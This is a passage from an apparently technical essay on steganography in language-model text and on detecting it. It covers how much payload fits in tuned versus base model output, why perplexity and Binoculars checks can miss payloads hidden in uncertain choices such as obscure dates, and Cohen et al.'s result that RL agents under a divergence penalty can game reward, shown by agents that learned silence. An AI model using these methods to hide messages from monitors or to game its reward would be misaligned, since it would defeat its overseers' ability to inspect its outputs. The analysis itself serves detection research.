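Developers train a base model to predict text from many sources, then usually tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Published measurements suggest that this tuning makes a large difference to the payload. The range-coding scheme used base models to continue the first ten words of web texts, while Pang and Bai used instruction-tuned models. Both sampled from the full vocabulary without making likely words any likelier.

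| Model | Type | Entropy, bits per token | Payload, bits per token | Tokens for a 128-bit payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Base | 5.93 | 5.93 | 22 |
| OPT-1.3b | Base | 4.67 | 4.70 | 27 |
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 3.52 | 3.57 | 36 |
| Qwen2 | Tuned | 1.59 | 1.60 | 80 |
| Mistral v0.3 | Tuned | 0.80 | 0.79 | 161 |
| Llama 3 | Tuned | 0.67 | 0.67 | 190 |

The payload sometimes slightly exceeds the measured entropy because both are averages over a limited number of texts. The models also differ in size and age, and they responded to different prompts, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

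Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, provide a cleaner comparison, with base and tuned versions of the same models answering the same prompts. They took a hundred prompts for each task, generated a hundred responses to each, and added up the entropy along every response. The sum includes the decision to stop, which is a choice like any other and can carry part of a payload through the length of the text. They prove that the average of these sums equals the entropy of the complete response, so it is also the most that a secure payload could average. These are their results for Gemma 3 12B, converted to bits:

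| Task | Per token, base | Per token, tuned | Per response, base | Per response, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.2 | 0.21 | 703 | 82 |
| Coding | 1.4 | 0.06 | 710 | 23 |
| Sentence completion | 3.1 | 0.83 | 1,564 | 740 |
| Stories | 3.0 | 1.2 | 998 | 1,287 |

A typical coding answer from the tuned model has room for about three letters of unencoded text. Stories have more room after tuning because the tuned model writes longer ones, even though the entropy per token falls by more than half. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of a story fell from about 1,900 bits to 680, and for Qwen3 8B it hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues also found that tuning raised the correlation between a response's length and its entropy per token in 11 of 12 comparisons, so the extra length of tuned responses is not just predictable filler.

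*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) expresses the same narrowing as a branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has for its next token. Tuning usually reduces it by a factor of two to five, but at the start of a response it can fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits to 0.26. This may be partly because tuning steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model has fewer plausible continuations. The branching factor usually falls further as a text goes on, and it is lower still, at every length tested, in models trained to write out long reasoning.

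New information can make more next words likely again. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell as the model continued with its own text. It also rose when a model acting as an agent learned of an event that had disrupted part of its plan, though the rise was smaller in heavily tuned models. The amount of data that can be hidden per token can therefore change sharply within a single task, so the average is a poor guide to any particular passage.

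Deployment settings also affect how much can be hidden. In *Semantic Steganography*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested three existing schemes on ChatGLM2-6B, with settings that favoured likelier words and excluded the least likely ones. The payload was about 0.18 bits per token, or two to three bits per sentence. A version of the model that stored its weights less precisely could carry about 0.26 bits per token.

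Bai and colleagues then moved the hidden choice from individual words to the subject of the sentence. Their encoder picks a person, place or other entity according to its frequency in a collection of everyday conversations, and the model writes a sentence that mentions it. Each sentence carried about 28 bits, but the sentences were much longer, so the payload was only about 0.4 bits per token. The sentences had a perplexity of 870, compared with 2,027 for the model's ordinary samples, so a checker looking for text that is too probable could notice them. The subject also has to suit the conversation, and choosing it by its frequency in a general collection doesn't ensure that.

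Low entropy limits how fast a sender can transmit a payload, but it doesn't make the payload easier to detect. The limit would seriously hinder smuggling out a long document, but it matters much less if the sender and recipient have agreed on a list of signals in advance. At the rate measured for Llama 3, about thirty tokens can carry 20 bits, enough to pick one signal from a million.

### The argument that every payload leaves a trace

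In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, Shportko (2026) argues that hiding a message in a text while preserving its meaning always makes the text more complex, and that perplexity can reveal the increase. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no shorter way to specify them. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input.

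Let M₁ be the original text, P the payload and M₂ the altered text. Shportko defines the two texts as having the same meaning if there is some description S from which a program of fixed length can produce either of them. The theorem is

$$K(M_2)\ge K(M_1)+K(P)-O(\log n)$$

where n is the combined length of the texts, and the last term stands for a correction that grows only very slowly with n. The proof runs as follows:

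1. The recipient's program extracts P from M₂.
2. A short program can produce M₂ from S, so a short program can also recover S from M₂. Another can then produce M₁ from S, which means that M₂ determines both M₁ and P.
3. The sender's program produces M₂ from M₁ and P. M₂ therefore contains the same information as M₁ and P together, and has about the same complexity.
4. The sender chose P independently of M₁, so the complexity of the two together is about K(M₁) + K(P).

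The claim that S is recoverable from M₂ is flawed because the definition allows an S that no short program can recover from M₂. For comparison, a short program can copy the opening sentence out of a novel, but no short program can reconstruct the novel from that sentence. S could even be the original text with the payload attached, because the sender's program can produce M₂ from those two. Every embedding would then count as preserving meaning, including one that replaced a weather report with a recipe.

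The inference also proves too much. If S could be recovered from any text that can be produced from it, S could be recovered from M₁ too. A short program could then compute S from M₁, M₂ from S, and P from M₂, so the original text would already determine the payload. But the sender chose the two independently, and only a trivial payload could be both independent of the original text and determined by it.

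The theorem holds with the extra premise that M₂ and the recipient's program are enough to recover the original text exactly. M₂ must then contain two independent pieces of information. The premise fits a sender who keeps every detail of an existing text and adds the payload to it.

When a language model writes a new text, there is no original to preserve, so a payload can replace the random choices of words instead of adding to them. Suppose a text has a thousand positions with eight equally likely words at each, and everything else about it is fixed. Choosing the words of an ordinary text takes 3,000 random bits, and the text's complexity given the model is almost certainly about 3,000 bits. A stegotext can carry 3,000 encrypted bits in the same positions. Since 3,000 bits are enough to specify any text of this kind, the stegotext can't have the complexity of about 6,000 bits that the inequality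 implies.

The same can happen when an original text exists. If the sender overwrites a thousand of its word choices with payload bits, the meaning may survive, but nobody can reconstruct the original wording from the new text. The payload replaces the information in the old choices, so the new text need not be more complex than the original.

Even a real increase in complexity need not raise the perplexity. A language model can be used to compress a text to about as many bits as the text's total surprisal. Total surprisal plus the fixed length of the compression program is therefore an upper limit on complexity, but the complexity may be far lower. For example, a short program can print the first 10,000 digits of π, while a model that has not memorised them would assign them a total surprisal of about 33,000 bits.

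To connect surprisal with complexity, Shportko assumes that a model's average surprisal per token is within some error ε of the complexity per token for every text, and that the original and the stegotext have the same length. Suppose a payload adds three bits of complexity to a sentence of twenty tokens, or 0.15 bits per token. The surprisal could be ε too high for the original and ε too low for the stegotext, so the increase is certain to show only if ε is below 0.075 bits. For the digits of π, the error exceeds that limit by more than three bits per digit.

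Measurements on provably secure schemes show that a payload need not raise perplexity. With the range-coding scheme, which hid 5.93 bits per token in GPT-2's output, median perplexity was 81.05 for ordinary samples and 82.79 for stegotexts. If the payload had added its own length to the surprisal, it would have multiplied perplexity by about 61. For Llama 2, the medians were 74.99 for ordinary samples and 75.24 for stegotexts. On Llama 3, Pang and Bai found an average perplexity of 1.86 both with and without a payload. With a payload, perplexity was somewhat lower on Mistral and somewhat higher on Qwen2. These schemes do not start from an original text, so they fall outside the theorem's conditions, but they contradict the broader view that hidden information must appear as unusual words.

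### The Binoculars ratio

Shportko tests the prediction with the Binoculars score, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) to tell machine-written text from human writing. Perplexity alone is unreliable for this because it depends on the text's subject. *DACTYL* (2025), a paper on a collection of machine-written texts for testing detectors, repeats their example of a prompt asking for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. A model's answer will contain words that seldom occur together, so its perplexity may be as high as that of human writing.

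Binoculars divides the text's surprisal by the amount of surprisal one would expect in that context:

$$\text{Binoculars score}=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity})}{\log(\text{cross-perplexity})}$$

Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under a second, related model, averaged over all positions in the text. A score based on this measure rises when the actual words are more surprising than the two models' predictions would suggest. Human writing usually scores higher than machine-written text.

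This correction also affects the detection of hidden messages. Suppose the two models agree. At a position with eight equally likely words, each word's surprisal and the expected surprisal are both 3 bits, so the ratio is 1 whichever word the payload selects. If an encoder instead forces a bit into a choice between two words with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, selecting each equally often, the average surprisal is 2.55 bits and the expected surprisal is 0.19, so the ratio is about 13. The score can therefore detect bits forced into predictable positions, but it is no better than perplexity at detecting a payload in a choice between equally likely words.

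Shportko's experiment used 300 passages of one to six sentences from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. A program chose one of eight colours at random for each sentence, which encodes three bits, and Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the sentence to suggest that colour without naming it. For red, "months of effort" became "months of bloodshed and effort". A language model that saw only the rewritten sentence identified the right colour 95.7% of the time. Shportko also compared the scores before and after a language model paraphrased the encoded passages.

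| Version | Mean Binoculars score | Standard deviation | Colours decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 1.649 | 1.230 | 95.7% |
| Paraphrased after encoding | 1.338 | 0.728 | 54.8% |

A paired t-test, which compares each passage with its own paraphrase, gave t = 5.11. A difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a million, so the average score almost certainly fell. But the score fell in only 63.3% of pairs, so a checker who had both versions and always guessed that the higher-scoring one was encoded would be wrong more than a third of the time. Judging a single passage would be harder, because the average difference of 0.31 is small compared with the spread of scores among the encoded passages.

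Shportko attributes the drop to the removal of the payload, but the paraphrased passages still had much of it. Guessing among eight colours would succeed 12.5% of the time, compared with the 54.8% success rate for the paraphrases, and Shportko estimates that the usable payload fell from about 39 bits per kilobyte to 14. Paraphrasing also replaces some of the wording with a language model's usual phrasing, which could lower the score of a passage that never had a payload. Separating these effects would require scores for the untouched passages and for paraphrases of them. Shportko reports neither, so the experiment does not show that encoding raised the score above the original text's.

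It probably did in many cases, though, because this encoder selects words without regard to how likely they are. A random colour has nothing to do with the sentence, and "bloodshed" is an unlikely word in a remark about finishing a project. Shportko also cites earlier results for acrostics, in which the initial letters spell out a message. Acrostics also restrict word choice without regard to likelihood, and they raised Binoculars scores by more than two standard deviations.

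## Rare subjects and situations the smaller model has not seen

A reference model may give eight words the same probability because the sentence could really continue in eight ways, or because the model lacks the fact that determines the right word. Choosing among them to encode a three-bit payload gets the same score in both cases. But if only one of the eight words makes the sentence true, the payload will usually make it false, and anyone who knows the fact can notice the error.

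### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a lake in Sweden to illustrate the difference between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (knowledge) uncertainty. A sentence that begins "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and no amount of training would let a model predict which one comes next. This uncertainty is aleatoric. A sentence that begins "Vänern is the largest lake in" almost has to continue with "Sweden". If a model divides its probability among several countries, its uncertainty is epistemic, and a larger model or more training data could remove it.

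Nobody knows the true probabilities of words in ordinary prose, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute. They attributed a small model's uncertainty about the next token to missing knowledge when the large model was almost certain, and treated it as irreducible when both were unsure. They compared the 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA on Wikipedia articles. The missing knowledge tended to concern dates, people and technical terms. Small classifiers could often predict from the small model's internal activity where a larger model would be confident.

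If neither model has learned a date, both are uncertain about it, and this method wrongly classes that uncertainty as irreducible. A large model that had memorised an article would cause the opposite error, because it would be certain even of words that the writer could easily have changed. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore used articles that appeared after the models' training data ended.

Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025), in *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty without a larger model. They run one model many times and switch off random parts of its network each time. This produces a set of slightly different distributions, q₁ to qₘ, from which they calculate

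$$U_{\text{irreducible}}=\frac1m\sum_i H(q_i),\qquad U_{\text{knowledge}}=H\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_i q_i\Bigr)-\frac1m\sum_i H(q_i)$$

Suppose there are eight runs and eight possible years. If every run gives each year a probability of 1/8, each distribution has an entropy of 3 bits, and so does their average, so all 3 bits count as irreducible. If each run instead gives a different year a probability of 1, the average distribution is the same, but the individual entropies are zero, so all 3 bits count as knowledge uncertainty. A likelihood calculated from the average distribution is the same in both cases.

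Liu and colleagues found that, in small language models, a token's surprisal was a better indicator of knowledge uncertainty than the entropy at its position, while entropy was a better indicator of irreducible uncertainty. High surprisal is therefore some evidence of missing knowledge. Surprisal doesn't help when a model spreads its probability evenly, because every candidate then has the same surprisal. The method can also fail to detect missing knowledge when all the runs lack it. If the training data never mentioned a year, every run may give the same even spread, which the formulas would count as irreducible uncertainty.

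### A payload in a date

Suppose a biography of a little-known painter gives the year of her birth. The reference model narrows the choice to eight years and gives each a probability of 1/8. The capable model gives the true year a probability of 0.93 and each of the others 0.01. An encoder ignores the capable model's probabilities and uses three encrypted bits to choose one of the eight years.

| | Ordinary text | Text with a payload |
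|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal under the reference model | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Average surprisal under the capable model | 0.56 bits | 5.83 bits |
| Chance that the year is true | 93% | 12.5% |

The reference model gives every year the same surprisal, so no calculation on its scores can reveal the payload, including the two-sided and variance tests described earlier. But s diverges from p by 2.83 bits, so five such dates would give a checker who knew both distributions about 14 bits of evidence, or odds of roughly 18,000 to 1.

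Checking dates against a reference book would detect a payload nearly as well as using the capable model's probabilities. If a payload chose five dates, all five would be correct in only about one in 33,000 texts. Without a payload, the capable model would get all five right about 70% of the time. But the check requires the correct dates, which may be hard to find for an obscure painter. A single wrong date is also weak evidence of a payload, since the capable model gets 7% of dates wrong without one.

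The reference model's 3 bits of uncertainty overstate how much a sender can hide without changing p. A secure encoder, which follows the capable model's probabilities exactly, could hide only 0.56 bits per date on average. The other 2.44 bits come from the reference model's missing knowledge, and using them makes the text less accurate. If the capable model can choose among several true and equally suitable details, such as eight villages where the painter worked, the uncertainty is irreducible even though the subject is obscure, and the sender can use it without harming the text.

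### Calibration

A model is calibrated on average if its probabilities match the frequencies of the outcomes. For example, about 30% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.3 should occur. Ahdritz and colleagues note that language models are remarkably well calibrated in this sense when they answer questions, at least before developers tune them. This is useful evidence about a reference model in general, but it does not rule out the payload in the date. The reference model gives each of eight years a probability of 1/8, and one of the eight is right. If encrypted bits choose the year, each candidate still appears one time in eight, so the model is as well calibrated on the stegotexts as on ordinary texts.

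In a simpler example, committee reports end with either "approved" or "rejected". Half the committees approve 90% of applications and the other half approve 10%. A model that cannot tell which kind of committee wrote a report always gives "approved" a probability of 0.5. Half of all reports do say "approved", so the model is perfectly calibrated on average, but its probability is wrong by 0.4 for every report.

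If encrypted bits choose the word, "approved" still appears in half of all reports, and each word has a surprisal of 1 bit under this model. But for a checker who knows the committees, the average surprisal rises from 0.47 bits to 1.74, and each report supplies an average of 0.74 bits of evidence that the word choices are hiding a message. Twenty reports give odds of about 27,000 to 1. The checker can also count each committee's approvals.

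Calibration within contexts would require the model to be right for every kind of committee, and for every other relevant feature of a text. If that covered all possible contexts, q would have to equal p everywhere, and no small model could achieve it. *Multicalibration* is a compromise. Its developers choose a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as reports from one town, reports written in Swedish and reports about housing. For every group g in the collection and every probability v that the model states, they require

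$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{the token occurs}\mid q=v,\ \text{context in } g)-v\bigr|\le\text{tolerance}$$

If the collection includes the two kinds of committee, a multicalibrated model must give probabilities close to 0.9 and 0.1. A payload that forced an even choice would then raise the reference model's average surprisal by about 1.27 bits per report, and the likelihood check would work.

The multicalibration guarantee does not cover groups outside the collection, and the developers need examples of each group inside it. Rare subjects are therefore the hardest to cover. About 25 reports are enough to distinguish an approval rate of 90% from one of 50% with confidence, but if a subject comes up in one text in a million, collecting 25 examples means searching about 25 million texts.

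### Scores on unfamiliar material

A checker normally scores innocent texts and sets a threshold that few of them exceed. Texts on rare subjects push this threshold up because their scores vary widely. The reference model's average surprisal on a text depends on how much of that text's specific content was in the model's training data. One article about an obscure painter might quote a famous poem that the model has memorised, while another might list a dozen villages that were absent from the training data.

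For example, suppose innocent texts on familiar subjects average 3 bits per token, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between texts, and their scores follow a bell curve. A threshold just under 3.5 bits would wrongly flag 1% of them. Then suppose one innocent text in twenty is about a rare subject, and these texts average 4 bits with a standard deviation of 0.6. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, the threshold would have to rise to about 4.5 bits. A payload could then add almost 1.5 bits per token to an average text on a familiar subject without being flagged.

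Separate thresholds would restore the stricter limit for familiar subjects. Rare subjects would need a threshold of about 5.4 bits, which still leaves 1.4 bits of slack per token. Setting that threshold would also require enough innocent texts on each rare subject to measure the usual range.

A model can assign a higher probability to unfamiliar material than to its own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues measured this effect with an image model called Glow. Its average surprisal was 3.46 bits per colour value on new photographs of animals and vehicles, like those in its training data, but only 2.39 on pictures of house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per picture. A model trained on pictures of clothing averaged 2.96 bits on new clothing pictures and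 1.83 on handwritten digits.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other types of image model, and histograms showed that a few extreme pictures did not cause it. The difference was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. But when a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give higher likelihoods to the photographs.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) explains this with the sum introduced earlier, in which average surprisal is entropy plus divergence from the model. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they probably have lower entropy, which can outweigh their greater divergence. This can happen even if the model fits the familiar data perfectly.

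The averages can differ even when individual scores overlap, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also compare pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar item. If the difference between their scores has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unfamiliar item scores as more probable in at least a fraction 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. When μ is ten times σ, that fraction is at least 99%.

Entropy cannot be the whole explanation. If a collection of animal and vehicle photographs never overlapped with a collection of house numbers, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers zero probability, and the divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that imperfect models may be part of the cause. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) examines whether artificially raising the entropy of unfamiliar data better separates its scores from those of familiar data.

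The two-sided typicality test from the earlier section catches some of these cases but is weaker on subjects where the model is uncertain. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the typical set grows with the model's entropy. One extra bit of entropy per token allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ times as many typical texts of a hundred tokens. Texts from another source are then more likely to fall inside the set and pass. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that the test does not account for the entropy of the incoming data, so a change in entropy can cancel a change in divergence, as happened with the payload in the four-word example.

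These measurements come from images. A language model probably errs more often by assigning too low a probability to text on rare subjects, since it contains unfamiliar names and terms. But the model can assign a higher probability to forms, lists and other repetitive text than to ordinary prose, even if their subject was absent from its training data.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

A checker uses a reference model, trained on ordinary human writing, in the hope that it will give low probabilities to anything the writers would not do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) shows why even an ideal learner cannot always do this in new situations. The paper is about training AI agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn more reward. Developers often add a penalty for diverging from a base policy, to keep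 the agent from earning reward in undesirable ways. A policy gives a probability to each possible action, and the base policy is usually a model trained to predict what people would do.

The penalty measures D(agent‖base policy), the average evidence the agent's actions give that the agent, rather than the base policy, chose them. A low value means the agent stays close to the base policy. Whether it also stays close to the people the base policy imitates depends on how good the imitation is.

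Proposition 1 shows that two small divergences can coexist with an infinite one. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly also takes the action 1% of the time. The divergences are

$$D(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=0,\qquad D(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})\approx0.014\text{ bits},\qquad D(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{person})=\infty$$

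The last divergence is infinite because a single occurrence proves that the person was not acting. The example works with any positive probability in place of 1%, so making the two finite divergences smaller does not make the last one finite.

Training on examples normally controls only D(person‖imitator), which penalises an imitator for giving low probabilities to things people do. It penalises the imitator much less for giving some probability to things people never do. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies learning that controls D(imitator‖teacher) instead. Its analysis includes a condition that limits how much sequences with very large divergences contribute to the average. A bound on D(imitator‖person) would exclude the imitator in the example, for which this divergence is infinite, but ordinary training on examples does not provide one.

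An agent that takes a forbidden action 1% of the time may be a modest problem, but Theorem 1 concerns agents that do much worse. It uses an idealised Bayesian imitator, which starts with many hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves, gives more weight to those that predict the record well, and combines their predictions. In the version called Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out in full, the hypotheses are all the programs that could generate predictions. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

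Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as an agent's first opportunity to send an email to the White House. Let U be the function that measures how well a sequence of events satisfies the agent's goal, and let v be any value below the best that the agent could achieve. The theorem states that, once E happens, some policy π achieves more than v and has a divergence from the imitator ξ of less than

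$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\ \text{ bits}$$

K is again the length of the shortest program for something, ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. A reward that the agent simply adds up has a very short program. The third term is there because the program that searches for a good policy needs the number v ξ(h) to detect when it has found one. One can sometimes choose v so that this number is simple.

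The proof constructs an altered copy of every program that the imitator considers. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, then predicts that the person will switch to π. The alteration adds the same number of bits to every program, at most the sum above, which we can call Δ. Each copy therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. Because their predictions are identical before E, no amount of data from before E can change the ratio of their weights.

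When E happens, the altered copies together still have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it, and the divergence is at most Δ bits. If Δ were 20, for example, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The total divergence would be at most 20 bits, whether the agent took a hundred further actions or a billion.

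An agent with a limited divergence budget can imitate people for as long as necessary and save the budget for E. This can work even if the trusted person has no tendency to behave like π, as long as the record does not rule out that they might. The agent can then make a very improbable behaviour its regular one. If near-maximal reward requires unsafe actions, such as taking control of the reward, a moderate penalty may not prevent them.

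More training data leaves fewer events that are new, but Proposition 2 shows that this may help very slowly. As the record of past events gets longer, the complexity of the simplest new event still ahead grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the time steps of a clock as new events. Each step happens only once, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so however long the record is, some later step is simple to describe. A real agent might stop running long before that step, so the proposition does not show that a suitable event will occur in time. Cohen and colleagues draw a practical parallel with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after their developers have collected enormous datasets.

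Replacing the KL penalty with a limit on total variation distance would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent would then raise the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, even if the base policy imitated the trusted person perfectly. Such a limit lets the agent give a small probability to actions that the base policy never takes, which a finite KL divergence rules out.

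### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text but not tuned to follow instructions. An agent wrote a teacher's part in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A small program rated how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The base policy was Mixtral's own predictions for the teacher's words.

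Each conversation had 256 tokens and a fixed divergence budget, which the agent could use in any way. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) and four with 10 nats (about 14 bits). They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to send empty messages, because an empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which the program rated as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, silence had become a pattern in the conversation, so Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability. With 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so increased the reward. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for that change, and the agents produced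 silence less reliably.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agents against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agents against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 20-nat agents against 10-nat agents | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

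Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget. Although this halved the average budget per token, empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the agent switched to silence. A limit on divergence per token can therefore give a false impression of safety, for the same reason that dividing Cachin's divergence by length can.

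A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agents diverged further from the people in the training data than from the base model's imitation of those people. But nobody counted the conversations, and web pages may contain more blank turns than one would expect, for instance from formatting errors.

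The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect an imitator towards a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, but not the theorem's assumption that nearly optimal policies are simple *because* they are nearly optimal. Silence is simple for other reasons and happened to earn a good reward. Cohen and colleagues say that neither Mixtral nor the training process was strong enough to produce exactly the failure the theorem describes.

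Neural networks can also make the opposite error in unfamiliar situations, by being too certain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts on tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks' predicted range of actions shrank almost to nothing in positions that the demonstrations did not cover, where it should have widened. The penalty for a given departure from the predictions grows with the inverse square of this range, so agents were penalized enormously for departing from poor guesses. Rudner and colleagues got much better results with a statistical method whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations.

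The equivalent error in text can make a passage with a payload look more ordinary than one without. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.93 to the wrong birth year for the painter and 0.01 to each of the other seven, including the right one. The capable model's ordinary text then has an average surprisal of 6.58 bits at that position, because it usually gives the right year. If a payload chooses evenly among the eight years, the average falls to 5.83 bits, even though the year is now wrong seven times in eight. Since a reference model may be underconfident about one rare subject and overconfident about another, a single correction to its scores cannot fix both.

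### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator's weighted average with a more cautious rule, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had developed in 2022. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight. It keeps a hypothesis only if its weight is at least a fixed fraction of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it. With weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% and a fraction of one tenth, it keeps the first two. For each action x, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives:

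$$\nu_{\text{cautious}}(x)=\min_i \nu_i(x)$$

These minimum probabilities add up to less than one whenever the hypotheses disagree. The imitator uses the missing probability to ask the trusted person what to do. This makes it respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty:

| Probabilities of two actions | Weighted average | Cautious imitator | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hypotheses say 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
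| One says 0.9 and 0.1, the other 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 |

The averages, which weight both hypotheses equally, are the same in both rows, so an ordinary Bayesian imitator gives the same probabilities for a free choice as for a question whose answer it doesn't know.

If the true description of the trusted person is among the hypotheses and the fraction is small enough, the imitator will very probably keep that description forever. The cautious imitator then never assigns an action a higher probability than the true one, and it assigns zero to any action the person would never take. Divergence from the cautious imitator is therefore at least as large as divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also holds for the second.

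The drawback is that the imitator sometimes has to stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if its probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum over unlimited time is finite, so requests become rarer. For example, the probability could fall as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The full method is as impractical to compute as Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A collection of ordinary models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend that where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant hypotheses.

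Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, raised a different objection to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Someone replied that people can judge a wider range of results than of methods, and would gladly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved some steps they would not take themselves. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach reduces performance, and aim for an AI that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

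### What carries over to hidden payloads

The likelihood check uses a model of trustworthy writers in place of the writers themselves, which is the same substitution cautioned against in Proposition 1. A text can have an ordinary likelihood under the reference model and still contain something that those writers would never produce.

The proof of Theorem 1 also applies to some payloads, such as encrypted bits hidden in a choice of dates. After E, the altered programs can switch to any behaviour with a short description, including "choose dates at random". Encrypted bits look random to anyone without the key, so a longer hidden message does not need a longer description. The total divergence between this behaviour and an ideal imitator's predictions would therefore be at most a fixed number of bits, however many dates followed.

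However, a small divergence does not guarantee that a likelihood check will miss the payload. Average surprisal also includes the entropy of the text, which a checker with only the text cannot subtract. Suppose the imitator has learned the painters' dates and normally gives them an average surprisal of 0.56 bits. If the sender switches to random dates, their surprisal will be about 3 bits each even after the imitator adapts to the new pattern. A likelihood check could detect this rise, but there would be no rise to detect if the imitator had never learned the dates, because their surprisal would have been 3 bits from the start.

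The theorem also proves only that a suitable policy exists. A sender would still have to find places where the reference model is uncertain, and the recipient would need to know how to read them. The silent teacher is also unlike a careful sender, since any human reader would notice the silence. One of the LessWrong commenters suggested checking whether a summary of the text looks normal, in addition to checking the individual tokens. This would probably expose the silent teacher, but the painter's biography might pass even if every date in it came from a payload.

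A checker could adapt the cautious imitator by looking up the facts wherever plausible reference models disagree, instead of approving the text. If one model favours 1871 and another 1874, the checker would look up the date. But if the models learned from similar data and none has the answer, they may all spread their probability over the same eight years, and the checker would approve the text because they agree. The cautious imitator's guarantee excludes this situation by assuming that one of the hypotheses is right.

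Even with that assumption, the cautious imitator does not restrict payloads in free choices. If every hypothesis gives each of eight words a probability of 1/8, the cautious imitator does too, and encrypted bits can determine which word is used with no divergence.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method that limits payloads in free choices too. It requires several models and control over which answer reaches the user. In each round, an algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws a complete answer y from it. If the operator assumes that at least m of the models are safe, the algorithm accepts the answer with probability

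$$\frac{\text{average of the } m \text{ lowest probabilities for } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities for } y}$$

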